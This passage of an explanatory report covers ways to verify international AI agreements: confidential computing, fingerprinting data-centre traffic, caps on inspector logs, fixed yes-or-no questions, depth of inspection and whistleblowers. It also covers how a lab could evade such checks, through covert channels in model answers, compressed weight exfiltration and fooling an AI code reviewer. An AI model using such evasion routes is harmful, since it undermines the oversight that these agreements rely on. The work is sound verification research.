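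The technology is improving quickly. An earlier pilot in 2024, with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, used an old model, GPT-2, and five questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip. A frontier model needs many, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer chips can also encrypt the links between them. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code reviews now take more effort than the computing.

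### Checking what a whole data centre does

An inspectorate would also want to know whether a data centre was doing work the lab had not declared. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that fingerprints all the data entering and leaving the data centre. The inspector would receive only the fingerprints, and the lab would keep the data. She could later pick some fingerprints and require the lab to send the data behind them to a secure computer, which would repeat the calculations and report whether they match what the lab declared.

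The sample can be small. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are.

The device also addresses the fear that ruined UNSCOM's reputation, that inspection equipment might send home more than it should. Fingerprints look like random characters, so a stolen secret could hide among them. A piece of glass would therefore split the light in the cable to the inspector, giving the lab an identical copy of everything she received. The lab could recalculate each fingerprint and check that nothing else was being sent. Neither side would have to trust a processor the other had supplied.

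Nobody has built this device yet, and a dishonest lab could still smuggle information out in the wording of its model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could hide 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the calculations exactly would prevent most of this leakage, but the secure computer would need its own copy of the weights, which thieves could steal.

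### How much could an inspector carry out?

Limiting the size of the files inspectors take away protects weights well. A 1-gigabyte log from each visit could hold 0.05% of a 2-terabyte model, so stealing the whole model would take 2,000 visits. But a thief who could compress the weights by a factor of 100 would need only 20 visits, or less than two years of monthly inspections. The inspectorate should therefore limit the total size of all logs as well as the size of each one.

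The same limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A gigabyte of plain text holds more than 150 million words. A page describing a new training method takes up about 2 kilobytes, or 0.0002% of a one-gigabyte log.

Limiting inspectors to yes-or-no answers helps only if someone else chooses the questions. Suppose an inspector wants to know how much of a lab's training data is computer code. If she can ask whether it is more than 50%, then more than 25% or 75%, and so on, each answer halves the range, and ten answers give the share to within a tenth of a percentage point. The plutonium device avoided this problem because its three questions were fixed in advance. An AI treaty should also fix the questions in advance and limit how often an inspector can repeat one with a different threshold.

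### How deep should inspectors go?

A shallow inspection, such as counting chips in large data centres, would miss a good deal of forbidden research. Scher cites an estimate that developing about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. To find such small-scale work, inspectors would have to read code, question researchers or station auditors inside the lab, all of which would expose the methods the lab most wants to protect.

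Scher suggests that an AI model could read the lab's code and report only suspected violations. This would be an information barrier for research, but both sides would have to trust the model, and the lab might learn to fool it. The report could also reveal secrets. For example, one finding Scher describes is that a piece of code contains a novel training algorithm, from which a rival government would learn that the lab had something worth stealing.

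Asking for too much access can also leave inspectors with none. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets.

Some checks need little access to secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to verify an agreement. Three use technical devices, and the other three use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a state could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress, while the other three could start with little preparation. A whistleblower could report a secret training run through a confidential channel without explaining how the training works, but nobody knows how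 often whistleblowers would come forward in a country that punishes disloyalty.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include repeating a lab's declared calculations. The table shows how developed the main techniques are.

| Technique | What the inspector takes away | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres to count chips | Numbers and locations | Ready to use |
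| Managed access | Notes on what the site had to show | In force for chemical weapons, but no challenge inspection yet |
| Yes-or-no device for plutonium | Three answers | Prototypes built, never used under a treaty |
| Matching a running model to its fingerprint | One fingerprint per machine | The parts exist, but commercial AI services do not generally offer it |
| Testing a hidden model with hidden questions | Scores | Built for a small model on one chip |
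| Automatic audit of hidden code | A list of findings | Small demonstration |
| Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic | Fingerprints | Design only |
| AI review of research code | Suspected violations | Proposal only |

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined let customers check through its ordinary service that a model was running in a protected area. Gekker and colleagues still list confidential computing and methods for auditing AI companies among the field's most important unfinished tasks. For the next few years, inspectors would have to compensate for weak devices with more physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as a workable substitute in many cases.

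In a national or company lab, the inspectorate should begin with chip counts, fingerprints and hidden tests, and ask to read code only when one of these gives it a specific reason for suspicion. It should read the code on the lab's premises and take away only its conclusion. The lab could ask the inspectors to remove a secret from their report, but should not be able to change the conclusion.

A multinational lab can let its members' inspectors see more, because the members jointly own what they are inspecting and will not trust the model otherwise. The inspectors could work there permanently, in pairs from rival countries, on computers that cannot copy files out. They would still learn some of the lab's methods, but this matters little if their countries already share those methods. If the lab has kept its methods from some members, it should give those members' inspectors only the fingerprints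 and test results, and let inspectors from countries that already have access read the code.
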